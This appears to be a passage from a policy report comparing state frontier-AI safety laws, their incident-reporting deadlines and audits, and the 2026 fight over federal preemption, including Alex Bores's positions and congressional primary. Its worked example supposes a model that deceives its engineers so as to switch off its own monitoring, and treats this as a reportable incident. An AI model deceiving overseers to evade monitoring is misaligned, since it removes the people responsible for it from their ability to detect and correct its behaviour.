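Illinois has since added a third frontier law. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the act's core requirements as substantially the same as those of the California and New York laws.

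An example shows what the three laws will require together. Suppose a developer with more than $500 million in revenue operates in California, New York and Illinois. At 9 a.m. on Wednesday, March 1, 2028, its engineers find logs suggesting that a model has deceived them to switch off its monitoring. The deception occurred outside any test designed to provoke it, and it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody has been hurt and no injury is imminent. On Monday, March 6, the engineers confirm what happened. The event is a "critical safety incident" in all three states because the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* define the term in almost identical words.

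| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after having reason to believe it occurred | 72 hours after having reason to believe it occurred |
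| Deadline in this example | March 21, counting from confirmation | 9 a.m. on March 4 | 9 a.m. on March 4 |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | Also tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours | Also tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours | Also tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes, from January 1, 2028 |

The company has to send reports to four offices, but it can probably write one document for all of them. Each state asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short, plain description. If lives were in immediate danger, one call to a suitable law enforcement agency might satisfy the 24-hour rule in all three states, since none of them names a particular agency.

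So far, the patchwork of state laws mostly consists of duplicate requirements. A company that meets the strictest deadline also meets the others, and no state forbids what another requires. The example also supports Thierer's point about large states. Pozza, Scott and White call New York's 72-hour rule a marked departure from California's law in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. For a company that operates in both states, New York's deadline largely replaces California's in practice.

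As of December 2026, most of the duplication is still to come. Only SB 53 is in force, so an incident this month would require a report only to California. New York's reporting requirement begins on January 1, 2027, and a summary by Carahsoft, a technology vendor, gives the same date for incident reporting in Illinois.

The audit is the largest difference between the states. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the audit requirement the first in the country. Each year a large developer must hire an outside auditor with no financial interest in the company and give the auditor access to unredacted safety documents. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. In the example, the auditor would check whether the company had followed its published procedures for responding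 to incidents.

Illinois's rule on federal standards may also cause problems later. New York can accept an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting, but Illinois will accept a federal standard only if it also requires comparable independent audits. A federal law without audits could therefore replace New York's reporting rule but not Illinois's, unless Congress expressly preempted the Illinois rule.

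California and Illinois have both acted to prevent a patchwork of local rules within their borders. California's SB 53 overrides city and county rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois's SB 315 reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state. Each legislature set a statewide standard when it took power from local governments, whereas the moratorium Congress considered in 2025 would have limited state regulation without setting a national standard.

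### Promises the companies had already made

When asked in the December interview whether the RAISE Act was onerous, Bores said it was "largely based on voluntary commitments" that all the companies had already made, and that it would keep them from backsliding. He thought it covered about five to seven companies. He said its main duties were to publish a safety plan and follow it, to disclose critical safety incidents, and not to release models that fail the company's own tests. On the last duty, he drew a comparison with the tobacco companies, which knew before anyone else that cigarettes caused cancer and kept selling them.

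Companies had made two main sets of promises. Seven agreed to voluntary commitments with the White House in July 2023, and sixteen signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the time of the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. The White House group promised to test models before release, partly with outside experts, and to protect unreleased model weights. The Seoul group promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks and to set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable. New York's June 2025 bill, which required a published safety protocol and appropriate safeguards, matched these promises most closely on safety plans.

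Even the bill's release ban had a voluntary counterpart, since the Seoul signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Bores's description of a company bound by its own tests fits that promise better than it fits his bill, because each Seoul signatory could set its own thresholds, whereas a court could have overruled a company's judgment under the bill.

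The bill went furthest beyond the promises on reporting and enforcement. In 2023 and 2024 the companies agreed in general terms to share information about risks with governments, but they accepted no deadline for reporting incidents. The bill added the 72-hour deadline, the detailed testing records, the attorney general's access to safety protocols and the fines. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* notes that the bill also required annual safety reviews. The phrase "largely based on" is therefore fair for the safety plans but much less accurate for the rest of the bill.

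A critic could accept that the law overlaps with companies' voluntary promises and still call it onerous, because a company can revise a promise when circumstances change but may be fined for breaking a legal duty. Perault and Ramaswamy add that compulsory assessments of catastrophic harm could divert money and staff from more routine safety problems. For Bores, the purpose of the law was to make the promises hard to abandon. The New York and California legislatures gave another reason in their findings, writing that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily but that not all of them provide information consistent and complete enough to protect the public.

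The final law is closer to his description than the bill he was defending. It has no release ban, and companies can change their safety frameworks if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. A company can use its system card, the document many developers issue with a new model, as the required transparency report if the card contains the necessary information. The law's main additions to the voluntary promises are deadlines for reporting incidents, regular summaries of risks from internal use, registration, paying a share of the regulator's costs, and fines.

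## The national standard Bores supports and the 2026 fight over it

Bores objected that the moratorium and the executive order attacked state laws without putting a national standard in their place. He does not oppose every federal rule that binds the states, and in 2026 he ran for Congress on a national standard of his own. That year the White House and two members of the House also proposed combining preemption with federal rules. These proposals are a harder test of his position than a moratorium, because his warning about a regulatory vacuum may not apply to them.

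### The February 2026 framework

Bores released an eight-point AI plan for Congress in February 2026. By his count it contained 43 proposals, many on subjects such as children's safety, data privacy and data centers. One point was to make the RAISE Act national. Quartz had earlier reported that he saw the act as a roadmap for a federal safety law and preferred a piecemeal approach over one giant bill.

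Bores's proposed national standard would be stricter than New York's RAISE Act, which as amended requires no outside testing. *Proposed AI Policy Framework for Congress* (2026), a blog post summarizing his eight-point plan, lists independent safety testing, mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents, and ways to hold someone accountable when an AI system causes harm. Another point would fund the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that evaluates advanced models, and require developers to disclose key facts to regulators. The disclosures would be confidential, according to *The candidate at the center of the brewing midterm AI war*, an NBC News report reproduced by NBC News Clone.

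Neither summary mentions whether states could set stricter rules than the national ones, nor does the one in Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan*. But Bores told NBC that AI was advancing so quickly that most of the plan might need reworking. That is a reason to be wary of a national standard that states may not exceed, because if it soon goes out of date, nobody can strengthen the rules until Congress acts again.

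### Floor or ceiling

In an interview with the New York Editorial Board on May 7, 2026, Bores said of AI regulation that "most of it should be done at the federal level," with one national framework for most questions. He expected states to keep regulating their own elections, where he had passed two bills on AI in political advertising, and cities to decide how they use AI internally. The journalist Nicole Gelinas then asked whether states should be able to pass stronger rules than the federal ones. "In most cases," he replied. "It depends on the specifics of it." Gelinas moved on to the RAISE Act, and he did not give the specifics.

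He therefore leans towards a floor but would accept a ceiling on some subjects. It is unclear whether frontier safety is one of them.

Suppose Congress passed a national RAISE Act that required independent testing before release but not the annual audit that Illinois requires. If the federal law were a floor, a company would have to complete both the federal tests and the Illinois audit. If it were a ceiling, the company would only have to complete the federal tests, and Illinois could no longer require its audit. Bores's call for "one national framework" suggests a ceiling, while "in most cases" suggests a floor.

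A floor would also do little to reduce the patchwork of state laws, because each state could still add its own duties. One possible compromise would be for federal law to set a ceiling on paperwork, such as the format of an incident report, and a floor on safety precautions. Bores did not draw that distinction in the interview.

### The White House framework

On March 20, 2026, the White House released the legislative recommendations that Trump had ordered in December. The four-page document makes 27 recommendations in seven policy areas (Digital Health Insights, *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress*, 2026). Its central recommendation is that Congress preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens." States would keep their zoning powers and could still enforce generally applicable laws against AI companies (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). Neither exception would protect the RAISE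 Act, which applies specifically to frontier developers.

The White House's recommendations included federal action on some subjects, but not on frontier safety. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that welcomed the framework as a major step forward, noted that the framework proposed no transparency or safety testing requirements for frontier companies and no protection for whistleblowers. The foundation urged Congress to adopt national transparency rules soon. If Congress had followed the recommendations alone and treated New York's reporting duties as an undue burden, it would have removed those duties without replacing them. Bores's objection to the moratorium therefore also applies to the framework's treatment of frontier safety.

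### The Great American AI Act

The Great American AI Act is a harder case for Bores. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it on June 4, 2026, as a discussion draft, a text published for comment before it is introduced as a bill. In a Bloomberg Government op-ed, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, they credited California, New York and Illinois with "serious work" but argued that the risks of AI "don't stop at state lines."

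The draft's 45 sections range from AI lessons in schools to research computing. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, concentrates on those about catastrophic risk. Frontier developers would have to publish safety frameworks, describe the capabilities and test results of each new model, and report critical safety incidents. Some of this text comes almost word for word from California's SB 53. The draft also includes independent audits, which New York's law lacks. CAISI would license the auditors and receive $100 million a year. The Commerce Department could set minimum standards for the documents companies publish.

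In exchange, the draft would preempt for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model." Its definition of development includes training a model and deciding, before release, whether it meets safety thresholds. The draft exempts laws of general application and "post-deployment activities," a phrase Bullock finds opaque. The federal transparency and audit duties would also expire after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

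Much of the RAISE Act appears to fall within this definition, because its main duty is to publish a framework on how a company assesses a model's risks and decides whether to release it. The duty to report incidents involving models already in public use might survive under the exemption. Commentators disagree about how many state laws the draft would preempt, but Bullock writes that even those who read the clause narrowly expect it to preempt the frontier AI laws of New York, California and Illinois.

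New York would keep a role in enforcement. State attorneys general could enforce the federal standard alongside the U.S. attorney general and could choose to receive the companies' nonpublic filings, according to an FAQ from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). New York Attorney General Letitia James could still sue a developer, but under federal rules.

### Bullock's case against the draft as written

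Bullock, a legal researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, calls the draft the best publicly introduced federal framework for frontier safety. But he thinks enacting it unchanged would do more harm than good.

He argues that the federal duties would do more than duplicate those of the states. Under Illinois's law, AI companies choose and pay their own auditors, so he expects auditors to compete by causing their clients as little trouble as possible. A federal agency could write conflict-of-interest rules and revoke the licenses of lax auditors. He also points out that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a cursory safety framework, and that California has no realistic way to demand a better one. New York's new office can make rules, but he doubts that a state financial regulator could supervise California software companies as rigorously as the Commerce Department could.

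He objects to the breadth of the preemption. No existing federal preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating," so nobody can be sure how courts would interpret it. Bullock expects them to look at what a state law does in practice. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court held that a federal law on slaughterhouses preempted a California ban on selling certain meat, because the ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses. By the same reasoning, a state law on chatbots for children could count as a rule on development if companies could comply only by retraining their models. Bullock is more confident that the draft would preempt a Texas law against developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material, and the law that Colorado passed in 2026 to replace its rules on algorithmic discrimination.

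Bores is most concerned about the draft's effect on future state laws. He expects that as AI grows more capable, states will pass laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029 that would have been politically unrealistic in 2026. The draft would block those that regulate AI development. Congress passes laws much less easily than states do, so he fears the 2026 rules could remain in place indefinitely.

That last fear is hard to reconcile with a preemption clause that expires after three years. Congress could renew the clause only by passing another law, which Bullock himself argues is difficult. His point about the three years themselves is stronger, given how quickly AI has changed since 2023. He would accept what he calls one-to-one preemption, in which Congress displaces state rules on audits, transparency and incident reports only by enacting federal rules on those subjects.

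On June 16, 203 state legislators from 42 states, including 98 Republicans, also objected to the preemption clause in a letter to Congress, according to the Office of Senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026). The announcement does not list the signers, so it does not show whether Bores was among them.

Bores's view of the draft is unknown. In *The Politics and Politicking of AI with Assemblymember Alex Bores*, a podcast of July 24, he discussed his campaign with two legal scholars (Frazier, Bores and Rozenshtein 2026). The published summary lists the division of authority between the states and Washington as a topic, but it does not give his position or mention the draft. The draft contains several measures that his February plan called for, including funding for CAISI and independent scrutiny of frontier models, but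 it would also stop states from going further in regulating AI development for three years. Whether he would accept that exchange depends on the "specifics" he left open in May.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23 with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. It keeps the safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, and sets a uniform national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting on catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). This is close to the exchange Bullock had recommended. The bill would also bar states from setting stricter rules on the subjects the RAISE Act covers.

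Americans for Responsible Innovation, which helped organize the legislators' letter, found the new bill better but still objected to it. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the group's president, Brad Carson, said that preemption would begin immediately, while the market for independent auditors would take years to set up. Illinois could therefore lose its audits well before federal ones were available. Carson also said the preemption had no expiry date and that loose drafting might extend it to laws protecting patients and consumers.

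Congress could solve the first problem simply by delaying preemption of each state duty until the matching federal duty was in operation. The missing expiry date reflects a more basic disagreement about whether states should ever regain the power to go further, and Bores's answer in May does not settle it.

### The primary

Bores was meanwhile running in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District in Manhattan, where Representative Jerry Nadler was retiring. His main opponent on AI was Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political group that may spend without limit). Its funders include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It had raised more than $125 million by February, when Axios reported on the race, and it spent about $7.6 million against Bores.

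Leading the Future argues that Congress should lead on AI, and judges candidates by whether they support a national framework that preempts state laws. Its strategist Josh Vlasto told NBC that the original RAISE Act was an example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" that would slow American progress and help China.

Bores replied that the group was lying about its aims. "They don't want a national standard," he told NBC, saying it mentioned one only to justify preempting the states. In May he told the New York Editorial Board that its funders wanted no regulation at all. He noted that he had proposed a national framework himself and said, "If that's what they truly believe, they'd be supporting me."

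That inference is weak. A group could sincerely want a national standard and still oppose a candidate who wanted a stricter one and would let states exceed it in most cases. Bores has better evidence from 2025, when Andreessen Horowitz supported a moratorium with no national standard. That shows the firm was willing to accept preemption without federal rules, but not that it would reject every federal rule. A clearer test would be whether the group backs a bill that combines preemption with mandatory audits.

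Groups partly funded by Anthropic, an AI company that has supported more regulation, also spent money supporting Bores. On May 7 Ben Smith, one of his interviewers, said he had read that more was now being spent for Bores than against him. By June 22, the day before the vote, AI-backed spending for and against him had passed $15 million, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). If about $7.6 million of that was spent against him, the two sides spent roughly equal amounts, so it is hard to blame his defeat simply on being outspent by the industry.

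Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, a fellow Assembly member, in the June 23 primary. The result is a poor measure of what voters thought about preemption, though NOTUS's *This Democratic Primary Will Test if Voters Care About AI* (2026) had suggested it might help show how much AI mattered to them. One of Leading the Future's ads attacked Bores for his work at Palantir and the company's contracts with immigration enforcement, so the ad could have turned voters against him without telling them anything about state AI laws. Lasher also had Nadler's endorsement, and the field included Kennedy family member Jack Schlossberg and prominent Trump critic George Conway.

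Lasher did not run as the industry's candidate either. In a June 4 debate, he suggested that Bores would be beholden to the big technology interests supporting his campaign, Fortune (2026) reported. This criticism of Bores's donors does not show whether Lasher would let Congress override state AI laws. Without evidence that he favors preemption, his victory cannot count as support for it.

In May, Bores had also predicted that if he lost, members of Congress would conclude that trying to regulate AI would end their careers. Six House members introduced the FRONTIER Act a month after the primary, which counts against the strongest version of that prediction. But their bill includes preemption, so it does not show that members are willing to defy Leading the Future on the issue the group emphasizes most.

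### Who Decides and the next Congress

In September 2026 Bores launched a nonprofit called Who Decides. *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he wants it to help Democrats agree on AI policy. He told Fortune that "even the questions that are being asked are up for grabs."

He also kept working with legislators in other states. After OpenAI unveiled its GPT-6 Astra model, he joined the sponsors of the California and Illinois laws in urging AI companies to negotiate an independently verified agreement to slow the development of more powerful models. The lawmakers stressed in *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, published by Senator Scott Wiener's office, that the agreement would not replace state or federal action.

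Democrats are divided on preemption. Three House Democrats sponsored the FRONTIER Act, and one of them, Scott Peters of California, praised it for replacing "a fifty-state patchwork." But 104 Democratic state legislators signed the June letter opposing the earlier draft's preemption provisions, and a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment."

Those divisions have mattered more since the November midterms, which gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) think the new Congress could produce a federal standard and tougher oversight, but they do not expect the elections to end the patchwork of state laws. Trump can veto a bill he thinks leaves the states too much power, and most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate.

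The outgoing Congress has made little progress. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by September 17. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the FRONTIER Act since the day it was introduced and referred to two committees. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, and the RAISE Act will already be in effect by then.
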